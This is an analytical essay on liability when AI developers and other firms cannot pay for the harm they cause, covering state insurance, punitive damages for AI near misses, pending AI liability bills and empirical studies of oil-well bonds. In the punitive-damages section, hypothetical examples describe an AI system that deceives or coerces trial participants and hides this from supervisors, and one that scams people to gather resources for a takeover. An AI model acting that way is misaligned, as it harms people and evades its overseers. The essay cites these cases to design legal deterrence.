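Some AI catastrophes could cause more harm than any private insurer can pay for, and after the worst ones there might be nobody left to sue. One proposal is for the government to insure developers and charge them a fee based on their risk. Because developers pay the fee before any harm occurs, it can encourage care even if no court could collect damages.

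The government would set the fees by surveying experts, including the developers. It would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents give their own answers and predict how others will answer. Respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, which is meant to make honesty the best strategy. Developers may still have reason to answer dishonestly, since a developer could save far more by lowering its fee than it would earn from the survey.

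The fees could help pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors than to those with a few large contributors. The government would also learn from these choices which research developers considered most valuable.

If the fees were accurate, the firm in the example would need far less than $1,000 million to take efficient care. Its fee would be $100 million without care and $50 million with it, so it would spend $25 million on precautions. But a fee based on a survey can reward only the care that experts can detect. If they couldn't tell how well a developer tested its models, the fee would give the developer no reason to test them better.

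Developers could also raise money for victims by issuing catastrophe bonds. Investors would put money in a trust and earn extra interest for accepting the risk of losing it. If a catastrophe happened, the money would go to victims. Since the trust would hold all the money from the start, payment wouldn't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

A catastrophe bond by itself wouldn't make the developer more careful. If the interest rate stayed fixed for several years, the investors would bear the loss and the developer would save nothing by reducing the risk. Issuing new bonds each year would help if investors could tell which developers had become safer. The contract would also have to define a catastrophe clearly, which is fairly easy for a hurricane of a certain strength but much harder for a cyberattack in which an AI system may have been one of several causes.

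### How these remedies compare with a subsidy

| Remedy | Who provides the extra money | What they or the state must observe | Effect on care | Effect on activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confiscation and full subsidy | Taxpayers, when no accident happens | Accidents, their harm and the firm's assets | Efficient | Attracts too many firms unless the state limits entry |
| Liability for lenders or clients | Lenders or clients, who may pass on the cost | The firm's care | Efficient if they observe it and can pay; otherwise it may get worse | Can stop worthwhile projects |
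| Compulsory full insurance | Insurers, in return for premiums | The firm's care | Efficient if insurers observe it; otherwise none | Keeps out harmful businesses, and some good ones that can't afford premiums |
| Minimum assets | The firm's owners | The firm's assets | Improves if owners invest more | Keeps out some worthwhile firms |
| Shared liability for AI developers | Other developers | One another's risks | Improves only if developers police one another | Makes the business more expensive |
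| State cover for AI developers | Taxpayers, in return for fees | Each developer's risk | Improves as far as fees reflect it | Discourages harmful projects if fees are accurate |

Compulsory insurance or lender liability is better than the subsidy if an insurer or lender can observe the precautions that matter, because the firm takes the same care, the public saves hundreds of millions of dollars, and businesses that do more harm than good have a reason to close.

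The subsidy has an advantage only when outsiders can't observe the firm's care. Even then, the state should first see whether the owners can put more of their own money at risk, because that gives the firm the same incentive without using taxpayers' money. A subsidy makes sense only when the owners can't raise enough and the business is too valuable to close.

A state that wants firms to take care it cannot observe, and also wants victims fully compensated, could combine a subsidy with compulsory insurance, but the insurance would make the subsidy more expensive. The firm in the example would pay a premium of about $47 million for enough cover to compensate every victim. It would then have that much less to lose in an accident, so the state would have to raise the subsidy from $900 million to about $947 million to keep the firm as careful as before.

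## Changing the liability rule itself

A firm with $100 million can't lose more than $100 million, but the law can set the conditions under which it loses that money. Several economists argue that a better liability rule can lead a firm with the same assets to take more care, without extra money from taxpayers or lenders.

### A standard that poor firms will meet

The firm in the example ignores a negligence standard set at the efficient level of care, because being negligent costs it only $9.75 million on average. In *Optimal Negligence Rule Under Limited Liability*, Ganuza and Gomez (2004) argue that courts should set a lower standard of care for such a firm.

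The firm will spend up to $9.75 million to escape liability, so if the court requires precautions that cost slightly less than that, the firm will take them.

| Standard | Firm's spending on care ($ million) | Accident probability | Expected harm plus cost of care ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient care, costing $25 million | 0.25 | 9.5% | 95.25 |
| Care costing $9.75 million | 9.75 | 6.9% | 78.5 |

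The lower standard achieves more than four-fifths of what the full $900 million subsidy would. It does about as well as the second-best subsidy of $535 million, and the public pays nothing.

Ganuza and Gomez explain that a negligence rule contains a hidden subsidy, because a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen. A firm that finds the standard too expensive doesn't receive it. The victims finance the subsidy, since they have no claim against a careful firm. They still gain here because a negligent firm could have paid them so little, and their expected losses after compensation fall from $85.5 million to about $69 million.

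In Ganuza and Gomez's example, an accident causes harm of 10 and the injurer has assets of 2. The accident probability is 50 per cent if the court demands efficient care and 18 per cent if it lowers the standard to the highest level the injurer will meet. It would be 10 per cent if the injurer took efficient care.

A court that can't observe each firm's assets has to set one standard for everyone. In the first numerical illustration, where an accident does $100,000 of harm, a firm with $10,000 takes no care if the standard costs $2,303 to meet. The same firm would meet a standard that costs just under $1,000, which would cut its risk from 10 to 3.7 per cent. But a firm with $100,000 would then spend only that much too. In an industry with only these two kinds of firm, the lower standard is better when more than about a fifth of firms have only $10,000.

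Ganuza and Gomez accept that their rule doesn't work when firms can choose how many assets they hold, because it rewards those that move dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. They think it best suits individuals in everyday activities such as cycling, who rarely arrange their wealth to avoid lawsuits. The rule is harder to justify for companies that run chemical plants.

The gain disappears if a negligent firm does not have to pay for accidents that proper care would not have prevented. If the firm's accident risk is 9.5 per cent and meeting the standard would reduce it to 6.9 per cent, the firm pays for only about a quarter of its accidents. Negligence then costs it $2.9 million instead of $9.75 million, so it ignores the lower standard too. With this defence, the highest standard the firm would meet is the care it already takes under strict liability.

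### Inspecting the firm after an accident

A regulator could apply the same principle by inspecting a firm after an accident and confiscating its assets only if it had taken too little care. A careful firm would then keep all its assets, whereas punishing every accident equally gives it no credit for its care. Inspecting only after accidents also costs less than inspecting every firm every year.

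The inspectors don't have to be perfect. Suppose they detect deficient care 80 per cent of the time and wrongly condemn a careful firm 10 per cent of the time. The firm with $100 million would then meet a standard costing about $7.1 million, and its accident probability would be 7.3 per cent, slightly above the 6.9 per cent under perfect inspection but well below 9.5 per cent.

Inspection could also make a subsidy cheaper. Suppose the state pays the firm, and the firm loses the payment and its assets only if it has an accident and inspectors find that its care was deficient. With accurate inspection, a payment of about $168 million is enough to induce efficient care, compared with $900 million when the state observes only whether an accident happened. The state pays careful firms even after accidents, so it spends the full $168 million, about a fifth of the $850 million it would expect to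 spend without inspection.

These savings apply only to precautions that leave evidence, and an explosion can destroy the records. A firm that expects an inspection also has a reason to falsify its logs. The state must still reward the absence of an accident when nobody can establish afterwards what care the firm took.

### When care limits the size of the harm

The best rule also depends on whether care makes accidents less likely or less severe. *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest, 2003) compares these cases. When care makes accidents less likely, firms with fewer assets take less of it, as in Shavell's model. But when care can only limit the harm, a judgment-proof firm takes either the efficient amount or none.

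Suppose a plant has a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would cause $1,000 million of harm, and a $3 million containment system would limit the harm to $60 million. With the system, a firm that can pay for the smaller accident expects to spend $9 million: $3 million on the system and $6 million in damages. Without it, the firm expects to lose a tenth of what it owns. It therefore buys the system only if it owns at least $90 million.

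Higher damages make this problem worse. If a court doubled the damages for a $60 million accident, a firm with $100 million would lose everything with or without the system, so it wouldn't buy it. Boyd and Ingberman, in a 1994 paper that Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest discuss, proposed lower damages for this situation. If damages were halved, any firm with at least $60 million would buy the system. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest prefer a negligence rule, which lowers damages only for firms that take proper care. A firm that installs the system then owes nothing, so any firm with at least $30 million will buy it.

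A modest safety regulation can have a similar effect. According to Ganuza and Gomez, De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci found that combining liability with a mandatory standard below the efficient level can lead to full care when care limits the harm. If the law required a firm with $80 million to install the first $1.5 million of the containment system, stopping there would cost the firm $9.5 million on average, while completing the system would cost $9 million. This works only if the firm can pay for the accidents that happen with efficient care.

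Some judgment-proof firms take too much care of one kind. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, give two reasons. One is the discount Beard described on money the firm would have lost anyway. The other is that a firm may substitute precautions that prevent accidents for those that limit harm. The firm with $80 million loses $80 million in each accident without a containment system and would lose $60 million with one. Without the system it has more to lose, so it may spend more on prevention than the efficient combination requires, and nothing on containment. For example, a shipowner might buy an excellent radar and no lifeboats. If a regulator only told the owner to be more careful, the owner might spend still more on radar.

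### Charging more for small accidents

Boyd and Ingberman proposed higher damages for a different case, in which accidents vary in size and the firm can't control how bad they are. Suppose nine accidents in ten do $20 million of harm and the tenth does $820 million, an average of $100 million. A firm with $100 million in assets pays in full for a small accident but pays only $100 million for a large one, so an accident costs it $28 million on average. If courts added $80 million in punitive damages after each small accident, every accident would cost the firm $100 million, equal to the average harm, and the firm would have the right incentive to prevent accidents.

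Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest point out that a court could get the same result by charging the average harm after every accident. The court would then need to know only that average, not the firm's assets or how often accidents of each size occur. Charging the average fully corrects the firm's incentive if its assets are at least equal to the average harm. But it gives the firm no reason to limit the damage, so it suits only harms whose size the firm can't control. Where the firm can limit the harm, they recommend a negligence rule with damages equal to the harm done.

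### Near misses by AI systems

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for but could easily have caused a catastrophe that nobody could pay for.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so damages would ordinarily be $10 million. But the jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

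The developer could never pay $1 trillion after the catastrophe, but it might be able to pay $2 billion after the failed trial. If it expects to pay for the risk this way, it has a reason to reduce the risk, or to wait until it knows how.

Different incidents reveal different amounts about catastrophic risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the award to each plaintiff:

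S = N · (C_P / C_T) · (E_P / E_A)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. C_P is the plaintiff's ordinary damages, and C_T is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and E_A is the average of this measure across all payable harms. E_P is 1 if halving the risk of the injury would also halve the catastrophic risk, and 0.2 if it would reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10 per cent. A person whom the system deliberately deceived would usually collect more than someone harmed by an arithmetic error, because precautions against deception would usually do more to reduce the catastrophic risk.

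The formula also rewards developers for making catastrophes less severe, because that reduces N. A fixed average charge would not.

### When near misses are rare

An award of $2 billion covers a $2 billion risk only if the near miss was certain to happen. If the near miss had a one in ten chance, the developer would expect to pay just $200 million. The formula can correct for this because C_T is the harm expected beforehand. If the trial was expected to do $1 million of payable harm but did $10 million, punitive damages would be ten times N, or $20 billion. Weil suggests that juries could estimate C_T from the harm the system actually did, but that would remove the correction.

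The larger award brings back the original problem. If near misses have probability q and the developer owns A, it can expect to lose at most q · A because of them. The threat covers the whole catastrophic risk only if

q · A ≥ N

For a developer with $50 billion, a $2 billion risk would require at least a 4 per cent chance of a near miss, 20 times the chance of the catastrophe itself.

Weil acknowledges that his proposal works poorly if near misses are unlikely. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, he says that near misses don't have to happen, as long as developers expect that they probably would. His example of a near miss is a system that scams people to gather resources for a takeover until somebody shuts it down. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, worries about systems capable enough to do serious harm without being caught. Weil accepts that other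 policies would be needed if some dangers come without near misses.

One such policy is compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. Weil argues that insurers would also restrain developers who underestimate the risk of catastrophe and so worry little about being sued for it. But he understands that liability policies currently cover at most about $10 billion. A government that insured catastrophes in return for a risk-based fee could charge developers without waiting for a near miss, though it would have to estimate the risk before the system had failed.

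### Removing the warning but not the danger

A developer could respond by preventing the small incidents that lead to lawsuits while leaving the catastrophic risk unchanged. Weil's formula is meant to make this unprofitable. If the developer halves the chance of a near miss without reducing N, the award for each near miss doubles, so the developer's expected punitive damages stay the same.

This works until the award exceeds what the developer owns. If the developer with $50 billion reduced the chance of a near miss from 4 to 2 per cent, the award under the formula would be $100 billion, but the developer could still lose only $50 billion. Its expected payment would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion even though the catastrophic risk had not fallen. If it eliminated near misses, it would pay nothing. Weil recognizes this danger but sees no strong reason to think that the cheapest ways of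 preventing small harms would leave the large risks in place.

Developers might also avoid finding out how dangerous their systems are. Ramakrishnan (2026) warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that testing can create evidence for plaintiffs and expose a company to punitive damages for risks it knew about. Weil would base N on what the developer knew or reasonably should have known, so ignorance would not be a complete defence. But if the developer never ran a test, a court would still find it hard to work out what the test would have shown.

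### What juries would have to estimate

A jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil suggests that experts could test whether a system was capable of causing particular disasters and how likely it was to do so. The jury would then choose an estimate that a reasonable person could have made when the developer decided to train or release the system.

Weil doesn't think juries need to be precise. If their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low, developers will still expect to pay about the right amount. He adds that regulators also have to estimate these risks, and must do so before seeing how the system fails.

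Limited assets make random errors more serious than this suggests. Suppose the right award is $20 billion, but half of juries award $5 billion and the other half $35 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $25 billion in assets pays either $5 billion or $25 billion, an average of only $15 billion. The high awards therefore can't fully make up for the incentive lost to the low ones.

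Existing law is a more immediate obstacle. American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and constitutional due process limits how far they can exceed ordinary damages. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the ordinary damages. The economists Polinsky and Shavell had already argued that courts should use punitive damages to correct weak deterrence even without malice, but Weil acknowledges that courts didn't adopt their approach. He believes that state courts have the power to change the rule but probably won't, and he has more hope for legislation. A statute could also give developers notice before any case reached a jury.

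### Negligence or strict liability for AI developers

Weil combines punitive damages with strict liability. Under negligence, a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe. He also argues that courts deciding negligence cases rarely ask whether the defendant should have undertaken the activity at all. Strict liability would give developers a reason to look for new precautions, while negligence mainly encourages them to adopt established ones.

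Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, thinks negligence should be the main rule. In 2024, he, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate AI directly. In a 2026 article, he argues that courts can find it negligent to release a product at all if it is too dangerous, as an American court has held for drugs. He adds that strict liability could discourage developers from releasing systems whose benefits go largely to other people. To help victims, he would let juries infer negligence from clearly unacceptable behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide.

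He also relies on Shavell's finding that negligence has an advantage when firms can't pay. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause a $200 billion catastrophe and can choose among three safety programmes.

| Programme | Cost ($ million) | Risk of catastrophe | Cost plus expected loss of the developer's own assets ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 |
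| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic programme. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence would give it a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive programme. His numbers support this for the advanced programme, which costs $50 million and would free the developer from liability if courts accepted it as reasonable care. But the comprehensive programme costs $190 million more than the basic one and can save the developer at most $50 million in expected losses, so a developer interested only in its own expected profits would not adopt it.

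The comprehensive programme is nevertheless the efficient one. If a court required it, the firm would adopt only the basic programme, leaving a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If the court required the advanced programme instead, the firm would adopt it and halve that risk. Ganuza and Gomez's argument for a lower standard therefore applies even when the potential harm is $200 billion. But the lower standard would leave a 0.5 per cent risk, when the comprehensive programme could have reduced it to 0.1 per cent at a cost worth paying.

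Weil also expects victims to struggle to prove that proper care would have prevented the harm, because AI systems are hard to understand. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this burden of proof when it would defeat a whole category of deserving claims. If courts don't relax it for AI, negligence may encourage no more care than strict liability.

Ramakrishnan doesn't expect either rule to be enough. Strict liability would make evidence that a system is dangerous even more costly to a developer, because victims would have to prove only that the system caused the harm, not that the developer was careless. It might also encourage a developer to publish its model for anyone to download, since attacks would then be harder for victims to trace to that model. He concludes that governments or independent experts need to check how developers investigate and reduce risks before an accident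 happens.

### Laws and bills in 2026

Ramakrishnan finds that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to American AI developers. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product and so falls under the special rules for defective goods. In 2025 a federal court let a case against the chatbot company Character Technologies proceed, and the parties agreed in early 2026 to settle. Families have also sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, over suicides. California has barred defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

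Some proposed laws would make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the federal AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would allow product liability claims against AI developers and those who deploy their systems, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers states a model bill with a similar aim.

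An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would instead limit when people can sue over large-scale harm. According to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026), developers would qualify for protection if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. This resembles a negligence rule with a low standard. Most developers could afford to meet the standard, but publishing a report does not by itself make a model safer, and the standard would reduce risk only if meeting it required precautions that developers would not otherwise take.

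The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposed the opposite in July 2026. Its model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could not avoid liability by showing that it had been careful. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence.

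If one developer built on another's model, victims could collect the full amount from either. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that let others run and modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years. These provisions could make more than one company's assets available to pay a claim.

But the bill contains no insurance or asset requirement. If a developer with $50 billion caused $1 trillion of harm on its own, victims could collect only a twentieth of their losses. The bill also excludes passive investors, lenders, and independent cloud companies that supply computing power, although these are among the parties most likely to have the money to cover the rest. And it applies only after a catastrophe, so the existing limits on punitive damages would still apply to the near misses that Weil wants to use.

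## Do firms with less to lose take less care?

All these remedies depend on firms taking more care when they have more to lose. Economists have tested whether firms do so by studying their behavior after legal changes made them or their owners liable for more or less of the harm they caused, and by running laboratory experiments in which students played firms. Most of the results suggest that firms do take more care, but they concern fairly common accidents, everyday pollution and small sums of money. None of the studies tested a large reward for avoiding a rare catastrophe.

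### Texas oil and gas firms

Many oil and gas producers are too small to pay for the damage they can do. In Texas around 2000, a fifth of producers earned less than about $27,000 a year from production. Sealing an old well so that it doesn't leak typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*.

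In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every producer to post a bond, which commits an insurer or bank to pay if the producer does not meet its environmental obligations. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers priced the bonds according to a producer's ability to pay and its safety record. Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) used state records to study the law's effects. From March 2002, each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence. The state had assigned each producer's renewal month long before, so producers couldn't choose when the rule applied to them.

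Many small producers left the industry. The following table covers firms that were already producing before 1997. Each year runs from March to February.

| Size of firm | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
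| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small firms that stayed cut their output by about 5 per cent, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some expensive production, which may have done more harm than good, stopped altogether.

Environmental outcomes also improved after the rule. Firms leaving the industry had abandoned about eight unsealed wells for every 100 leases they operated, and this fell to two or three. Boomhower also found that violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts, in which a well erupts out of control, fell by 69 per cent. As Shavell's model predicts, the fall in violations came from small firms. Violations by large firms, which could already pay for most of the harm they caused, hardly changed.

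The figures combine the effects of some firms becoming more careful and some of the worst firms closing. Both make accidents less likely, but a no-accident subsidy could only make firms more careful, because it would give careless firms a reason to stay in business. The bond also brought in insurers who checked each firm's record, so the improvement doesn't come only from firms having more to lose.

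The evidence on blowouts is less certain than the evidence on abandoned wells. Boomhower could count blowouts only for Texas as a whole, because the records didn't reliably identify the firms. The fall in blowouts also began in June 2001, nine months before the first firms needed bonds. Firms may have been improving their safety records to get a better price from insurers, but something else might have changed too. Boomhower checked the other rules that Texas introduced in those two years and found them mostly procedural. Compared with neighbouring Louisiana, which had no such law, the fall was 51 per cent.

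Blowouts in Texas were also fairly common, with about ten a year for every 100 active drilling rigs. That is close to the 10 per cent accident probability in the running example and far above the risk of a nuclear disaster.

### When parent companies gained protection

The Texas law gave firms more reason to be careful, but a 1998 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Bestfoods*, gave some corporate groups less. It made it harder to hold a parent company liable under CERCLA for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. Some regional appeals courts had previously held parents liable more readily than other courts had, so the decision changed the law in only some parts of the country.

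Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared subsidiaries in the two groups of regions. Toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 per cent in the regions where parents gained protection, relative to the other regions. Subsidiaries in the protected regions invested less in equipment to reduce pollution, and Akey and Appel found no evidence that they produced more or that corporate groups moved production between plants.

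The increase came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay for a clean-up. A parent's liability matters most for these, because a rich subsidiary can pay the bill itself. This makes *Bestfoods* a more direct test than the Texas bonds of whether firms with less to lose take less care, since no insurer was involved and the study doesn't depend on bad firms leaving.

An increase of 5 to 9 per cent is modest, however, given that everything the parents owned outside the subsidiary was now protected. They still had other reasons to limit pollution, including environmental regulation. And emissions build up through everyday operations, so we can't tell from this result how a parent would respond to a small chance of a disaster.

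Comparing small firms with large ones is another, weaker test. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) studied accidental releases of toxic substances under state versions of CERCLA, only some of which imposed strict liability. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe overall, but in the states that had it, smaller firms were associated with more releases. Alberini and Austin had earlier found that small firms accounted for a disproportionate share of acid, ammonia and chlorine spills under strict liability.

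States choose their own liability laws, and a state with many spills has more reason to adopt strict liability. In state totals for 1987 to 1995, strict liability appears to make spills less serious only after the estimates are adjusted for that difference. The link with small firms may exist because they have less to lose and so take less care, or because strict liability leads large firms to hand their most dangerous work to small ones.

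### Moving the danger to firms with fewer assets

Under the second explanation, firms choose how much they stand to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for evidence of this in industries whose workers may fall ill many years after exposure to a hazard. The delay gives a company time to move the dangerous work into a separate firm, which may have closed by the time anyone sues.

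Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial changes in the number of small corporations entering risky industries. They concluded that companies might be moving dangerous work into separate firms on a significant scale. But this evidence is indirect, because small firms may enter an industry for many reasons, and their number doesn't show whether they took less care than the companies that had done the work before.

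More recent research looks at pollution directly. The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies in a corporate group was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions. This is only a correlation, and groups with dirtier businesses may already have had more layers.

In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed American oil and gas wells as firms sold them to one another. Low-earning wells were sold especially often, and tended to go to firms with lower revenues. After a sale, wells produced about as much as similar wells that had not changed hands, and their new owners were less likely to seal them. This fits better with firms using sales to escape the cost of cleaning up than with small firms buying old wells because they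 can run them more cheaply. However, owners who expected to abandon a well may also have been the keenest to sell.

Previous owners of offshore wells can remain liable for the cost of taking them out of service. After the producers Fieldwood and Cox went bankrupt, earlier owners had to pay for this work on old wells, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *When wells go idle*. A seller that may have to pay later has a reason to find a buyer who can afford the work.

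Firms that already rearrange their businesses to avoid paying damages would have an even stronger reason to look poor under Strand's policy.

### Experiments with students

In a laboratory, researchers can set how much each participant has to lose and observe how much care they take. In *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021) divided 240 students into pairs. In each of 20 rounds, each pair caused 500 units of harm unless its members spent money to reduce it. Each member then had to pay for half of the remaining harm, up to what they owned. In some sessions, a participant who could pay also had to cover any part of their partner's share that the partner could not pay.

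The efficient amount was about 13 units each. The ranges below cover both versions of the rule.

| Assets of the two participants | Average spending by the richer one | Average spending by the poorer one |
|---|---|---|
| 120 and 55 | 12.6 to 13.1 | 7.8 to 9.0 |
| 120 and 20 | 15.5 to 15.9 | 0.9 to 3.1 |
| 80 and 20 | 2.1 to 3.4 | 0.6 to 1.4 |

Participants with 20 units spent almost nothing on care because they expected to lose everything anyway. Their richer partners spent more to compensate, but only if they had 120 units. Partners with 80 units did better by also spending nothing and going bankrupt. This matches the theory that judgment-proof firms take either a great deal of care or none when care can only limit the size of the harm.

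The difference grew with experience. Richer participants with 80 units spent about 8 on average in the first round, but almost nothing by the last. If pairs had spent the last-round averages, those with 120 and 55 would have reduced the harm from 500 to 60 or 70, while those with 80 and 20 would have left it above 480.

Two other experiments seem to contradict this. In *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, Angelova, Armantier and colleagues (2013) recruited 192 students, who earned their starting money by doing sums. Each of the 180 who went on to the main experiment had 40 units and, in each round, a 5 per cent chance of an accident that would wipe out another participant's money. Spending one unit reduced the chance to 1 per cent. The victim would lose either 30 units, which the participant could pay, or 50, which was more than the participant had.

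| Liability rule | Chose care when the victim could lose 30 | Chose care when the victim could lose 50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 53% |
| Strict liability | 68% | 64% |
| Negligence | 69% | 72% |

In the experiment, being unable to pay in full made no significant difference to care, as the theory predicts for the amounts used. Under strict liability, care was worth buying for anyone who could lose at least 25 units. Participants who could pay in full stood to lose 30, and those who could not stood to lose everything they had left, which was at least 35. To test the effect of low assets, the experiment needed some participants with less than 25. It did show the judgment-proof problem, since under liability people were no more careful when the harm rose beyond what they could pay.

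Liability had a much smaller effect than the theory predicts. Participants interested only in money would have bought care whenever they were liable and never otherwise, so liability would have cut the accident risk from 5 to 1 per cent. In the experiment, the average risk fell from 3 per cent to 2.4 per cent under strict liability and 2.2 per cent under negligence. Participants bought care in half of their choices even when they faced no liability, and declined it in a third of their choices when liability made it worth the price. If firms behaved like this, a subsidy would prevent fewer accidents than Strand's model predicts, at about the same cost to the public.

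Angelova and colleagues found that liability changed behaviour mainly among participants who described themselves as selfish. A company run for its shareholders may behave more like these participants than like the average student, but an experiment that paid people less than €9 on average can't establish that.

Liability may also weaken people's concern for others. In the second half of the experiment, participants who faced no liability took more care when the victim had more to lose, but those who faced liability did not. In an experiment reported in *Laws and Norms*, liability instead made people more considerate of strangers, even when enforcement was too weak to make carelessness unprofitable. Neither experiment shows how paying people to avoid harm would affect their concern for others.

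### When limited liability increased care

Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, found that limited liability made people more careful. They gave 160 students 80 units each, which they could spend on reducing the chance of an accident that would do 90 units of harm. The efficient amount to spend was 20 units. When participants knew the risk, those with limited liability spent 33 units on average, compared with 23.4 for those who had to pay for all the harm.

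The reason is the discount Beard described on spending money that a firm would lose in an accident anyway. The chance of an accident was 87 per cent without care and still 59 per cent after the efficient spending, so a participant with limited liability who spent another unit would probably have lost it anyway. The discount is tiny for rare disasters, so this result gives little reason to expect judgment-proof firms to be too careful about them.

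In the experiment, participants had little financial incentive to spend more. With limited liability, their expected payoff was 24.84 units if they spent 40 units and 24.81 if they spent 20, a difference of a fraction of a cent, so money alone can't explain their choices. When Lampach and colleagues hid the exact probabilities, average spending was almost the same under the two rules, at about 29 units.

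This experiment also comes close to testing Sproul and Zilberman's idea of paying firms in advance. The researchers gave everyone another 100 units at the start, but only participants with unlimited liability could lose them. With this money at risk, participants could pay for all the harm, and they took nearly the efficient amount of care. But they had accidents more often than not, and none of these three experiments offered a bonus for avoiding an accident.

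### Deposits for leaving a site clean

Governments already use reclamation bonds, which resemble a no-accident subsidy. A company must provide a bond before it drills or mines, and gets it back if it leaves the site clean. As under Strand's policy, the company ends up with more money if it avoids the harm, but the money comes from the company or its insurer instead of from taxpayers.

A bond encourages a company to clean up a well only if losing the bond would cost about as much as the work. Bonds on federal land are usually too small for this. *Reform Federal Oil and Gas Bonding*, by Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful public spending, reports that the average bond in 2019 was $2,122 per well, while clean-up cost between $20,000 and $145,000. A company with an average bond that abandoned one of the cheapest wells would lose $2,122 and save $20,000. The bonds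 for 99.5 per cent of wells were too small to cover even a $20,000 clean-up.

The government then has to pay. GAO's *Oil and Gas* (2019), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that between July 2017 and April 2019 the agency responsible for federal land identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the bonds were too small. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) reports that there were at least 15,913 known abandoned wells on federal and tribal land by the end of 2021.

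State bonds have similar problems. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* compared bonds with the cost of sealing abandoned wells in 13 states and found that in 11 of them, the bonds were too small to cover the cost of sealing the average well. ProPublica's *The Rising Cost of the Oil Industry's Slow Death* reports that, by states' own estimates, cleaning up their wells would cost $151.3 billion if the work fell to governments.

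In April 2024, the federal government raised the minimum bond for a single lease to $150,000. That would pay to clean up seven wells at $20,000 each, but only one at $145,000. Ho suggests setting bonds according to a well's depth, location and distance from groundwater, since these affect the cleanup cost.

Setting every bond at the full cost of cleanup could also be excessive. Publicly funded cleanup of about 2,150 well sites in six states cost about $145 million, but its estimated benefits were only $30 million to $40 million. Some benefits are hard to measure, but a company's stake should match the harm an abandoned well would do, which may be less than the cost of sealing it.

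The Texas rule suggests that bonds can greatly reduce the number of abandoned wells, but abandonment is easier to prevent than a rare accident. Every well eventually needs sealing, an owner who seals it is sure to get the bond back, and an inspector can check whether the work was done. A company that takes every precaution against an explosion may still have one, and a careless company will usually get its bond back.

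A bond's effect also depends on who provides the money. A company that deposits its own cash loses the whole deposit when it leaves a mess. If an insurer provides the bond, the company pays only a premium, and may lose nothing more if it has no assets left when the insurer seeks repayment. The bond then encourages care mainly through which companies the insurer chooses to cover and what it charges them.

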